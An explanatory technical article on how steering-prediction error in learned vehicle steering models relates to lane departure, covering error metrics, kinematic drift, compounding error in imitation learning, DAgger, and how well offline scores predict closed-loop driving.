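# What Prediction Error Says About Physical Danger in Learned Vehicle Steering

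## What does a steering model predict, and what do "error" and "hazard" mean?

Learned vehicle steering uses neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, to keep a vehicle on its path. The network receives images of the road, usually from a camera behind the windscreen, and its output determines, directly or through further software, how far the front wheels turn. Researchers have built such systems since the late 1980s, and related systems now provide driver assistance in ordinary cars. Developers usually score a network by comparing its outputs with what a human driver did on the same stretch of road, but people in and around the car care whether it stays in its lane and hits nothing. How well the score reflects this depends partly on what the network outputs.

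### Three designs

The oldest design is the steering regressor, a model that outputs a steering angle, or an equivalent such as the curvature of the turn, as a continuous number. It descends from ALVINN, a small network that drove a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a network with 45 output units, each standing for one curvature between sharp left and sharp right. The van steered along the curvature of the most active unit. The correct unit was the one whose curvature would bring the van to the road centre seven metres ahead. On new simulated road images, the network came within two units of the correct one about 90% of the time, but this figure does not measure how wide a path the van needed. Separately, the network drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second.

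Strictly, 45 output units can represent only 45 steering directions. Pomerleau's follow-up, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, cut the number to 30 and took the centre of mass of the activity around the strongest unit, which allowed finer corrections and made the output effectively continuous. The modern reference point is NVIDIA's DAVE-2. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) collected about 72 hours of human driving and trained a network of about 250,000 parameters to turn one camera image into one number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. On a straight road r is infinite, so 1/r is zero. Using 1/r also made the output independent of a particular car's geometry.

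In a system that uses a lane detector, the network estimates where the car is in its lane, and a separate controller, which is ordinary control software, computes the steering. *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (Lee, 2026) gives an example in a racing simulator. A network uses a single camera to estimate the car's heading angle and its sideways offset from the lane centre, and a controller with a model of the car's dynamics turns these estimates into a front-wheel angle. Because the controller produces the steering angle, the network's own error is an error of position and heading.

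A planner outputs the path itself as a series of future positions, or waypoints, for a controller to follow. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) explains that a steering angle does not alone determine a real car's path, which also depends on the car's dynamics and geometry, the road surface and the sideways slope of the road. A single angle also does not show where the car will head next, and it is hard to combine with obstacle detection. NVIDIA's later PilotNet therefore outputs a trajectory, and its training examples each contain 100 points spaced one metre apart.

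Most current research systems are planners. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's move from camera-to-steering regression to waypoints and trajectories. *Addressing the Waypoint–Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Rodríguez-Vidal, Villalonga and colleagues, 2026) explains that most recent benchmarks and training pipelines are designed for waypoints, so a model that outputs steering directly needs an added vehicle model before it can be scored on those benchmarks. NVIDIA also lists a planned trajectory first among the outputs of Alpamayo 2 Super, its 2026 model for robotaxis.

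Many cars already on the road instead use lane keeping assist, which depends on camera perception of the lane markings. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that it came with 86.3% of model year 2023 vehicles in the United States, up from 1.4% for 2015. Direct steering output is also still used in openpilot, comma's open-source driver-assistance system, which steers while the driver supervises. Since version 0.9.6, according to comma's notes for *openpilot 0.9.7*, its model has directly predicted a desired curvature, much the same quantity that DAVE-2 output in 2016. By the 2026 release, *openpilot 0.11*, lane lines were used only for display. The boundary between designs is not sharp, though. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted a recent openpilot model with a planning output to produce eight positions covering the next four seconds,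 which a separate controller tracks.

### Scoring the output

For a steering regressor, the error on one frame (one camera image) is the predicted angle minus the angle the human driver used. Three averages of it dominate the literature. With n frames, recorded angles a and predicted angles â:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat a_i - a_i)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\hat a_i - a_i|$$

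MSE is the mean squared error, and MAE is the mean absolute error. The misclassification rate is the share of frames to which a model assigns the wrong class. Some driving models output classes directly, but for a regressor the evaluator must create them by dividing the range of angles into bins. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) uses a threshold σ to classify angles below −σ as left, angles of σ or more as right, and all other angles as straight.

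Take four invented frames, in degrees at the front wheels, with negative angles to the left and a threshold of 1°.

| Frame | Recorded angle | Predicted angle | Size of error | Recorded class | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | straight | straight |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | straight | right |
| 3 | −3.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | left | left |
| 4 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | right | right |

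The MAE is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 4)/4 = 1.5 degrees. The MSE is (0.25 + 0.25 + 1 + 16)/4 = 4.375 square degrees, and frame 4 contributes over nine tenths of it because squaring gives large errors more weight. Only frame 2 is misclassified, with an error of half a degree, so the misclassification rate is 25%. Frame 4 counts as correct, even though the model predicted a third of the steering needed for the bend.

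The rate also changes with the threshold, even though the model's four predictions stay the same. At 1.5°, frame 2 counts as "straight" again and the rate drops to zero. At 2.5°, frames 3 and 4 are both wrong because the predicted 2° now counts as "straight", and the rate is 50%.

None of the three scores depends on the order of the errors, and MSE and MAE don't depend on their direction either. One-degree errors that alternate between left and right give the same MSE and MAE as one-degree errors that all point left, although only the second series steadily pulls a car to one side. The usual score for planned trajectories is displacement error, the distance between the planned positions and those the human driver reached.

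### What "steering angle" refers to

Papers on steering are careless about the units of their error scores. "Steering angle" can mean the angle through which the driver turns the steering wheel, the much smaller angle of the front wheels on the road, or a normalised value between −1 and 1, where 1 stands for full lock. Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues, for instance, multiply their network's normalised output by a maximum front-wheel angle of 0.6 radians, about 34°. Suppose a car has that limit and a steering ratio of 15 to 1, which is plausible for a passenger car, so that turning the steering wheel 15° turns the front wheels 1°. The same error then has the following values in the different units.

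| Scale | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised, −1 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Front wheels, degrees | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Steering wheel, degrees | 5.2 | 27 |

Here, an MSE of 0.0001 and an MSE of 27 describe identical steering, although the first looks much better. Converting between them requires the steering ratio and the maximum angle, so if a paper omits these, readers cannot translate its MSE into a movement of the car. Normalised values also cannot be compared directly between vehicles. Lee's controller limits the front wheels to 30°, so 0.01 on a scale based on that limit would be a smaller angle than in the table. DAVE-2 avoids this problem by using curvature, which describes the turn rather than the steering mechanism. Some cars do not accept angle commands, and according to the notes for *openpilot 0.11*, openpilot sends some car models a steering angle and others a torque.

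### Recorded driving and live driving

In offline evaluation, which many papers call open-loop, the tester feeds recorded images to the model and compares its outputs with the recorded human steering. The outputs don't move the car, so the next image always shows the road from where the human drove. In online, or closed-loop, evaluation, the outputs steer a real or simulated car, and the next image shows the road from wherever that car has ended up. The natural scores for online evaluation are driving results. Codevilla and colleagues measure the share of trips completed, the fraction of the distance covered towards the goal, and the kilometres between infractions such as collisions or driving on the pavement.

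A recorded drive therefore doesn't show what happens after the model makes a mistake. Pomerleau ran into this problem in training. A person steers down the middle of the road, so a network trained only on that person's driving gets no off-centre views and never learns to steer back. He therefore made 14 extra copies of each image, shifted by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees, each with a corrected steering direction. DAVE-2 was also trained on shifted and rotated images, with labels that would bring the car back to its place within two seconds.

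Online tests can also run in simulation. NVIDIA's simulators replay real video and warp each frame to match the simulated car's viewpoint. This closes the loop between steering and camera input at low cost, but the warping distorts the images. Bojarski and colleagues report that in mid-2019, PilotNet's simulator scores kept rising while its driving on the road grew less stable. The networks had learned to steer using these distortions, which no real camera produces. Retraining on hand-labelled lane centres instead of the paths human drivers took largely removed the effect.

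### Error, deviation, hazard, harm

Discussions of steering safety often confuse output error, vehicle deviation, hazard and harm. An output error is the difference between the network's output and a reference value. Vehicle deviation is a distance on the ground, usually the car's sideways distance from the lane centre or the intended path. A hazard is a state of the vehicle that can lead to harm, such as having two wheels across the line. Harm is injury or damage. We can measure output error on the model alone, so it belongs to the component level. Deviation and hazard belong to the system level because measuring them requires a whole vehicle, real or simulated. Safety standards for road vehicles grade hazards by severity, exposure and the chance that someone can still avert the harm, and output error is not a direct input to any of these grades.

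At each link between the four, either one can occur without the other. Output error need not produce deviation. Early in the PilotNet work, mislabelled training data made the predicted path jitter from frame to frame, but the test car still drove reasonably well because a heavy vehicle smooths out rapid changes. Deviation can arise without any fault in the network. When Gao and colleagues passed their model's plans to the simulator's controller unaltered, the car spun in 32 of 433 test scenes because the controller steered when a plan required more braking than the brakes could give. They solved this by adding a software layer between the plan and the controller.

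Yang and colleagues analysed 39,800 seconds of driving in real traffic, across 13 production models. They looked at moments when the driver was not controlling the steering and the dashboard reported that lane keeping assist had detected the lane, but a second vision system watching the same road had low confidence in the markings. Over the next three seconds, the car's sideways position varied about 60% more than when the dashboard and the second system agreed. This links poor perception to deviation but does not establish a hazard, because a car can wander more and still stay well inside its lane. Human drivers also wander, and in NVIDIA's recordings their position typically varied around the lane centre with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. Even a hazard causes no harm if the driver takes over in time or the next lane is empty.

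### Autonomy, the first outcome measure for DAVE-2

Bojarski and colleagues did not rest their 2016 case on prediction error. They reported autonomy, the share of time the car drove without human help. In their simulator, an intervention occurred whenever the car was more than one metre from the lane centre; the simulator then put it back in the middle. They assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds, and computed

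$$\text{autonomy} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{number of interventions} \times 6\ \text{s}}{\text{elapsed time in seconds}}\right) \times 100\%$$

Ten interventions in 600 seconds give a score of 90%, which means a human has to take over once a minute on average. This counts six seconds per intervention. If each counted as three seconds, the same drive would score 95%.

This is a system-level measure and much closer to safety than MSE, but it leaves out most of what makes a departure dangerous. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane reaches the line after drifting 0.9 metres, so it can put a wheel over the line without triggering an intervention, which happens at one metre. Every intervention counts the same, whether the car was drifting towards an empty shoulder or an oncoming lorry. Because the simulator then resets the car, it doesn't show how the departure would have ended.

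On real roads, the team measured the fraction of time the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. On a typical drive in New Jersey it was about 98%, or one intervention every five minutes if each counts as six seconds. They also drove 10 miles (16 kilometres) of the Garden State Parkway, a divided highway, with no interventions. That run is limited evidence of reliability, because the 2020 paper reports that early PilotNet averaged about 10 kilometres between interventions on the same road. If failures come at random at that rate, about one in five 16-kilometre runs would have no interventions.

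By 2020 the team had switched to measuring the mean distance between failures. The best version averaged about 500 kilometres between failures on highways, and the simulator recorded a failure as soon as any wheel touched a lane boundary. Other groups define failure differently. In the benchmark that Gao and colleagues used in 2026, a run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays four metres or more from its route corridor. A car that drifts two metres out of an ordinary lane and returns would fail both of NVIDIA's tests but could pass this one.

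## How does a steering error turn into a car leaving its lane?

A wrong steering angle changes the car's heading rather than moving it directly sideways, so the sideways displacement starts small and grows faster the longer the error lasts. Speed, the duration of the error and the model's next outputs determine whether the car moves a few millimetres or leaves its lane, but an average such as MSE doesn't measure any of them.

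### From angle to displacement

The usual simple description of a car's motion is the kinematic bicycle model. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and it assumes that each wheel rolls exactly where it points. Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues use it to turn a network's steering outputs into positions on the road. For a car with heading θ, speed v, front-wheel angle δ and wheelbase L (the distance between the axles), the sideways position y and the heading change at the rates

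$$\dot y = v\sin\theta \qquad\qquad \dot\theta = \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta$$

Suppose the car starts in the middle of a straight lane, pointing along it, with a constant steering error δ in radians. For small angles, sin θ is close to θ and tan δ is close to δ. The heading then grows steadily, as θ ≈ vδt/L. The sideways speed is v times the heading, and adding it up over time gives

$$y \approx \frac{v^2\,\delta\,t^2}{2L}$$

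In a car with a steering ratio of 15 to 1, a constant error of 2° at the steering wheel puts the front wheels off by 0.133°, or 0.00233 radians. With a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, the car is 0.27 metres off centre after one second at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and 1.08 metres off after two. At 10 m/s (36 km/h), it is 0.04 metres off after one second and 0.17 metres off after two. The MSE measured at the steering wheel is 4 square degrees at both speeds.

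The distance travelled, d, is vt, so the formula can also be written y ≈ δd²/(2L), which doesn't depend on speed. The fast car and the slow car follow the same curve over the ground, but the fast car covers it faster, so there is less time to correct the steering.

The formula also works in bends if δ is the difference between the car's steering angle and the angle the bend needs. In *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measure the car's position and heading relative to the path it should follow. The heading error then grows at the car's turning rate minus the path's turning rate. A car that steers 2° too little in a gentle bend therefore leaves its lane in the same way as a car that pulls to one side on a straight road.

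The kinematic bicycle model's weakness is that it leaves out tyre slip, which the equations of Vu and colleagues include. A tyre must slip a little to produce sideways force. Most passenger cars turn less for a given steering angle as speed rises, so the formula tends to overstate the drift on a highway. If slip halved the car's response at 25 m/s, for example, the calculated times for that speed would all be about 40% longer.

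### How far, and how soon

One limit for judging these displacements comes from *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), a study of attacks on automated lane centring. It counts an attack as successful if the car reaches the lane line before an average driver could react.

The lane margin is the distance from the side of a centred car to the lane line, or half the difference between the lane's width and the car's. Sato and colleagues used a Toyota RAV4, which is 2.13 metres wide including its mirrors, and standard American lanes of 3.6 metres on highways and 2.7 metres on local roads. The margins are therefore 0.735 metres and 0.285 metres. Because mirrors stick out further than tyres, a car that drifts this far has a mirror at the line but its wheels still inside the lane. A car that is already 20 centimetres off centre, an ordinary amount of wandering for a human driver,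 has only 8.5 centimetres left on that side on a local road.

The 2.5-second time limit comes from California's handbook for commercial drivers, which gives an average of 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and 0.75 to 1 second to act on it. British guidance and the US National Safety Council use 3 seconds, and Sato and colleagues took the lowest figure to avoid overstating their attack. These are reaction times for braking. The argument for applying them to steering is that a driver whose car steers itself has to start steering, much as drivers ordinarily have to start braking. Real drivers may well be slower. Sato and colleagues cite a simulator experiment in which 40% of drivers did not react in time to avoid a crash 6.2 seconds after Tesla's Autopilot failed.

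Solving the formula for time gives

$$t \approx \frac{1}{v}\sqrt{\frac{2Ly}{\delta}}$$

With the 2° error and the highway margin, the car travels √(2 × 2.7 × 0.735 / 0.00233), or about 41.3 metres, before it reaches the line. At 25 m/s that takes 1.65 seconds.

| Speed | Time to highway line | Time to local-road line | Displacement after 2.5 s | MSE (square degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 4.1 s | 2.6 s | 0.27 m | 4 |
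| 20 m/s | 2.1 s | 1.3 s | 1.08 m | 4 |
| 25 m/s | 1.7 s | 1.0 s | 1.68 m | 4 |

At 10 m/s, an average driver has time to react on either road, though only just on the local one. At 25 m/s, the car is well into the next lane before the driver reacts.

A car takes at least 2.5 seconds to reach the highway line if its constant steering-wheel error is no more than 5.5° at 10 m/s (an MSE of about 30) or 0.87° at 25 m/s (an MSE of about 0.76). The tolerable angle falls with the square of the speed, so the tolerable MSE falls with the fourth power. A single MSE threshold for all speeds would be far too strict in town or far too lax on the highway.

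### Constant and alternating errors

If the error stays at 2° but changes sign every 0.1 seconds, the MSE is still 4, but the car drifts much less. At 25 m/s it gains a sideways speed of 5.4 centimetres per second during the first tenth of a second and loses it during the next, so each full cycle moves it 5.4 millimetres sideways. After 1.65 seconds, when the constant error would have put the car on the lane line, it is about 4.4 centimetres off centre. This drift depends on how the series begins. If the first error lasts only 0.05 seconds, the car weaves over a width of about 1.3 millimetres and has no net drift.

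What matters is how slowly the error varies. Suppose that it swings smoothly between 2° left and 2° right with a period of P seconds, and that nothing corrects it. Apart from any steady drift left over from the start, the car then weaves to each side by

$$\frac{v^2\delta}{L}\left(\frac{P}{2\pi}\right)^2$$

At 25 m/s, a steering error that swings back and forth every 0.2 seconds moves the car sideways by half a millimetre. With a period of 2 seconds the car moves 5.5 centimetres, and with a period of 10 seconds it moves 1.4 metres, though all three errors have an MSE of 2. A slow swing is about as dangerous as a constant error. A fast one barely moves the car, which is why the frame-to-frame jitter in early PilotNet did little harm.

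So an evaluator interested in lane departure should at least report the average signed error over a second or two of driving, alongside the average size of the error. The signed average is close to zero for jitter and close to 2° for the constant pull.

### How later steering absorbs an error

So far the error has continued regardless of where the car was. But a good model steers back as the car drifts, because each new image of the road shows the car further to one side.

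Suppose a model steers correctly except for a constant pull of 2°, and that it adds a correction of k degrees at the steering wheel for every metre the car is off centre. The car drifts until the correction cancels the pull, which happens 2/k metres from the centre. With k = 5 the car settles 0.4 metres to one side. It stays in a highway lane, but it would be over the line on the local road. Staying inside the local-road margin takes a correction of at least 7° per metre. (This assumes that the model also responds to the car's heading, which damps the motion. Without enough damping the car overshoots.)

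The strength of this correction has little to do with the MSE, as a comparison of two invented models shows. Assume that a human driver's position varies around the lane centre with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, as in NVIDIA's recordings, and that the driver steers 5° back towards the centre for each metre the car is off. Model A copies the driver exactly but adds the 2° pull. Model B has no pull and responds to heading as the driver does, but it steers 1° *away* from the centre for each metre the car is off.

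| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on recorded frames | constant 2° | 6° per metre off centre |
| MSE (square degrees) | 4 | 1.44 |
| Driving on a highway | settles 0.4 m off centre | drifts out of the lane |

Model B's MSE is (6 × 0.2)² = 1.44, about a third of Model A's, because the recorded car is rarely far from the centre. When Model B drives the car at 25 m/s, with a heading response just strong enough to keep Model A from overshooting, the car's distance from the centre doubles about every six seconds. If the car starts 10 centimetres off centre, it crosses the line after about 18 seconds.

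Vu and colleagues designed a training method that accounts for how equal errors can have unequal consequences. Their network imitates a model predictive controller, a program that repeatedly plans a short series of steering commands at the lowest total cost and carries out only the first. To score a network output, they force the controller to begin with it, let the controller plan the rest of the series as well as it can, and record how much the total cost rises. This increase measures the damage that remains after the best possible correction. It is small where the car has room to recover, but the same angle can raise the cost much more near a sharp bend or when the steering is already close to its limits.

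### How fast the steering can move

Limits on how fast the steering can turn also keep the effect of an isolated error small. In the version of openpilot that Sato and colleagues attacked, the software can change the steering angle by at most 0.25° in each 10-millisecond control step. The lane detector processes a new frame every 50 milliseconds. If it gets one frame completely wrong and the controller commands 90°, the steering moves by only 1.25° before the next frame arrives. According to Sato and colleagues, the car then moves sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at 45 mph (20 m/s).

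The bicycle model gives about the same number. Holding the steering wheel at 1.25° for the whole 50 milliseconds moves the example car sideways by 0.27 millimetres. But this only covers the movement up to the next frame. If the model's prediction for that frame is right, the steering needs another 50 milliseconds to return, and by then the car points about 0.03° away from its lane. It keeps drifting at roughly a centimetre per second until the model corrects the heading. This is still harmless, since the correction normally takes only a few frames.

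A run of wrong frames is another matter. If every frame demands full steering in the same direction, the angle grows by 25° per second, and the displacement grows with the cube of time:

$$y \approx \frac{v^2\,c\,t^3}{6L}$$

Here c is the rate at which the front-wheel angle changes, 0.029 radians per second for the example car. At 45 mph the car reaches the local-road line after 0.73 seconds, or about 15 frames, so the printed road patch that Sato and colleagues use as an attack has to mislead the lane detector over many consecutive frames.

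The same limit also slows the correction. Suppose the lane detector recovers just as the car reaches the line. The software takes another 0.73 seconds to straighten the wheels. By then the car's displacement has grown sixfold, to about 1.7 metres, and the car is still pointing outwards. A driver who grabs the wheel can turn it faster than the software can.

### When one mistake leads to the next

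Model B failed because it had learned the wrong response to being off centre. This is a typical risk in imitation learning, where a network is trained to copy an expert's actions, here a human driver's. The driver's recordings contain few off-centre views, so the network's outputs become less reliable after a small error, and the next error takes the car further from the centre. Researchers call this loop compounding error. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) traces the first observation of it to Pomerleau's work in 1989 and describes it as a recurring problem in self-driving.

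The best-known result on how bad this can get comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. The form with the clearest conditions is in a follow-up paper, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010). Divide a drive into T steps, and let each step have a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 whenever the car is outside its lane. Let ε be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the *expert* encounters. Then

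$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where J is the expected total cost of the drive. The reasoning is short. Over T steps in the expert's situations, the learner makes Tε mistakes on average. In the worst case, a mistake takes it somewhere from which it never recovers, so that it pays the full cost for the rest of the drive, which is at most T steps.

A one-minute drive with ten decisions per second has T = 600 steps. Suppose the learner deviates from the expert once in 10,000 decisions. If mistakes did not affect later steps, we would expect 0.06 bad steps, but the bound allows up to 36. For a ten-minute drive of 6,000 steps, the numbers are 0.6 and 3,600. Beyond 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes, the bound exceeds the number of steps in the drive, so it no longer limits how many can be bad.

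This is a worst case, but errors can compound in this way. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. It errs at a rate of ε when tested with the correct previous item, but in use it has to rely on its own previous prediction. With the numbers for the one-minute drive, their formula gives about 17 expected mistakes, nearly 300 times as many as one would expect from the test error.

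Driving usually goes better than this, because a car 20 centimetres off centre can steer back. The bound has no term for recovery, so it applies equally to a learner that corrects itself within a second and one that never does. An error score from recorded driving does not distinguish between them either. *DriveMLP* (2026) still cites a version of the bound, with an extra factor of two, to argue that planners should train in closed loop.

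### Training on the learner's own mistakes

If the trouble is that the learner never sees its own situations in training, the obvious remedy is to show them to it. This is what Ross and colleagues proposed with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. Train the learner on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the learner drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert label each of these situations with the action they would have taken.
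4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones, retrain, and return to step 2.

In early rounds, the expert can do part of the driving so that a poor learner doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach. After the last round, the developer keeps the version that does best in validation.

The theory changes in two ways. The error rate ε now refers to the situations that the *learner* encounters, and a new quantity, u, limits how much a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The bound becomes

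$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\varepsilon$$

Suppose an expert needs at most two seconds, or 20 steps, to undo any single mistake, so u is 20. For the one-minute drive with one deviation in 10,000 decisions, the bound falls from 36 bad steps to 1.2, and it grows in proportion to the length of the drive instead of its square. This improvement depends on u being small. Beside a cliff, one wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive even if an expert takes over, in which case u is as large as T and the bound does not improve. The two values of ε also need not be equal, because the situations a learner gets into are usually harder for it than the expert's.

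Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart. A linear model steered the kart at a fixed speed, using the game's images to set the steering five times per second. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off, and the researchers counted falls per lap. With ordinary training on the expert's laps, adding laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never after 15. The test involved one track and a very small model, but it isolates the cause well, because extra data helped only when it included the learner's own mistakes.

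DAgger is awkward to use on a real car because a half-trained network has to drive, and a person has to say how they would have steered in a situation they did not create. NVIDIA avoided both problems for DAVE-2 by training on shifted and rotated images, as Pomerleau had done earlier, but these images cover only the displacements the developers chose.

Newer methods keep the idea but drop the live expert. In *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026), which deals with trajectory prediction, the model continues from positions it predicted itself, and training compares its next prediction with what happened in the recording. The title refers to a problem in related methods. If the training signal can flow back through the earlier step, the model may learn to change its first prediction to make the second easier, and then it never learns to recover. Vu and colleagues address the risk of letting an unfinished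 network drive by using a network to collect data only if it passes a mathematical stability test, which requires an energy-like measure of the car's deviation to shrink at each step.

### Steering angles are continuous

The T²ε bound is useless for steering regressors because it counts an action as wrong whenever it differs from the expert's at all. That makes sense for a choice between left, straight and right, but a regressor's predicted angle almost never matches the recorded one exactly. A prediction of 3.02° counts as wrong if the expert steered 3.00°, so ε is practically 1 however small the regressor's MSE.

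*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that error can grow faster than quadratically with the number of steps. The paper constructs control problems that look harmless, in which the expert acts smoothly and without randomness, and the effects of any disturbance die away quickly, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. For any training method, in at least one of these problems the learner's error in live operation exceeds the best achievable error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, up to a ceiling. The factor in the proof is 1.05 per step, or about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The result applies to learners whose actions depend smoothly on the current situation alone, apart from random noise of a fixed kind.

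The proof uses two systems that behave identically wherever the expert goes. Elsewhere, a correction that steadies one destabilises the other, and the learner can't tell from the recordings which system it is in. Making no correction would be safe in both, but a learner that copies the expert closely has to make some correction, so in one of the two systems a tiny initial error grows at every step.

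Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on such a system. During a single training run, the error on held-out expert data fell while the error in live operation rose. A developer who chose the version with the lowest held-out error would have ended up with one of the worst versions in live operation.

The rate of 1.05 is specific to the constructed system and should not be applied to cars. A car with a constant steering error drifts in proportion to the square of time, which is much slower than exponential growth. Exponential growth requires a steering response that makes the displacement worse, as in Model B. Unlike the constructed system, though, a car that points slightly off its lane does not straighten itself when nobody steers. For systems that may be unstable without control, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from expert recordings can rule out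 exponential growth, even if it uses memory or randomness. But this result also concerns the hardest system in a family whose dynamics the learner doesn't know, whereas the dynamics of a car are well understood.

### When errors do not compound

The same paper identifies conditions under which live error stays in proportion to the error on recordings. The most important is that the car *with the learned model steering it* is stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance shrinks by at least some factor ρ per step. The learner's expected total cost in live operation then exceeds the expert's by at most

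$$\frac{C}{1-\rho}\,(2+K)$$

times the total steering error on the expert's data, where K is the most that the model's output can change per unit of change in the situation, and C is a constant of the system. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and K = 1, the factor is 30, and it stays 30 however long the drive lasts. Model A is in this position, and Model B is not. Because engineers know how cars respond to steering, they can check for stability or build it into training, as Vu and colleagues do.

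A second condition is that the expert's driving is stable and covers a broad enough range of situations around the ideal path. When this holds, plain imitation is enough, and the live error grows at most in proportion to the length of the drive. Human drivers provide some of that range by wandering off the ideal path, and shifted images add more.

Some evidence suggests that the danger of compounding errors can be overrated. Robot builders often let a robot carry out several predicted movements before it looks again, which is commonly thought to help by giving errors fewer chances to compound. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on manipulation tasks in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, using networks that saw only the last two frames. Compounding errors did matter, but whether the demonstrators had relied on memory had a much stronger effect. Human drivers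 also rely on memory, for instance of a sign they have just passed, so a steering model's poor live driving does not by itself prove that its errors are compounding.

*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) reports that, in a widely used driving simulator, a trained model left its lane or the road, steered back and continued along its route, although its training data contained no recoveries. This observation is informal and has no success rate, but the paper proposes a test that would provide one. The tester places the car 1, 2 or 3 metres to either side of the lane centre, pointing straight ahead or turned by 15° or 30°, and lets the model drive. A run counts as a recovery if, within five seconds and without a collision, the car is less than half a metre from the centre and within 5° of the lane's direction, and stays there for a second. Starting offsets of a metre or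 more are beyond both lane margins, so a test of lane keeping would need smaller ones as well. The share of recoveries at each offset would show how large a deviation the model can still correct.

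## How well does error on recorded driving predict how a model drives?

In theory, a model with a low MSE can hold its lane or leave it, depending on how long its errors last and how it responds to being off centre. To find out how often low error and good driving go together in practice, researchers usually train many models, score each one on recordings, let each one drive, and calculate how closely the two sets of results agree.

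### Forty-five models in a simulator

Later work builds on the study by Codevilla and colleagues, who trained 45 networks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The networks controlled only the steering and received commands such as "turn left at the next intersection". A scripted expert with full knowledge of the town controlled the throttle and brake. The networks differed in size, cameras, training method and amount of training data (from 0.2 to 80 hours). The team tested each network at 11 stages of its training. Each driving test consisted of 25 trips, and the main measure was the success rate, the share of trips completed. The main figures come from tests in a town and weather that were not in the training data.

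The team measured the agreement with the Pearson correlation coefficient, which is 1 or −1 if the points lie exactly on a straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. More error should mean fewer completed trips, so the coefficients here are negative, but they are usually quoted without the sign. For MSE on ordinary forward-camera recordings, the coefficient was 0.39, so a straight-line relationship with MSE accounts for about 15% of the variation in success rate (0.39² ≈ 0.15).

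This relationship is loose for individual models. In the town used for training, a model with an MSE of 0.0004 completed 21 of 25 trips, and a model with three times that error, 0.0012, completed 24, though this difference could be due to chance. The evidence is clearer in the new town, where two models had the same MSE, 0.0066, but one completed 1 of 25 trips and the other completed 14.

Codevilla and colleagues also compared two models with similar prediction errors. One was trained to minimize squared error using the forward camera, the other to minimize absolute error using three cameras. Both often strayed from the expert's steering, and the plots show no obvious difference except one large error by the first model in a turn. When the models drove, the first crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, while the second completed most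 of its trips.

A long recording can easily hide an error like that. Suppose a model is wrong by 0.3 on the normalised scale for one second in ten minutes of driving. This adds only 0.00015 to its MSE, much less than the difference in MSE between the 84% and 96% models.

### Other ways to average the error

Codevilla and colleagues then tried other scores on the same kind of recording. In the formulas, v is the car's speed, and Q uses a threshold σ to classify a steering angle as left, straight or right.

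| Score | Formula | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\hat a_i-a_i)^2$ | 0.39 |
| MAE | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\lvert\hat a_i-a_i\rvert$ | 0.61 |
| Speed-weighted error | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\lvert\hat a_i-a_i\rvert\,v_i$ | no improvement |
| Cumulative speed-weighted error | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left\lvert\sum_{t=0}^{T}(\hat a_{i+t}-a_{i+t})\,v_{i+t}\right\rvert$ | no improvement |
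| Quantised classification error | share of frames with $Q(\hat a_i)\neq Q(a_i)$ | 0.65 |
| Thresholded relative error | share of frames with $\lvert\hat a_i-a_i\rvert\ge\alpha\lvert a_i\rvert$ | 0.64 |

Quantised classification error is another name for a regressor's misclassification rate. Thresholded relative error allows a larger error where the road needs more steering. With α = 0.1, the model may be off by 0.6° when the expert steers 6°, but on a perfectly straight road any error counts. The measure is so strict that all four invented frames used earlier to illustrate MSE would count as wrong, and the models in the study's table had error rates between 89% and 99%.

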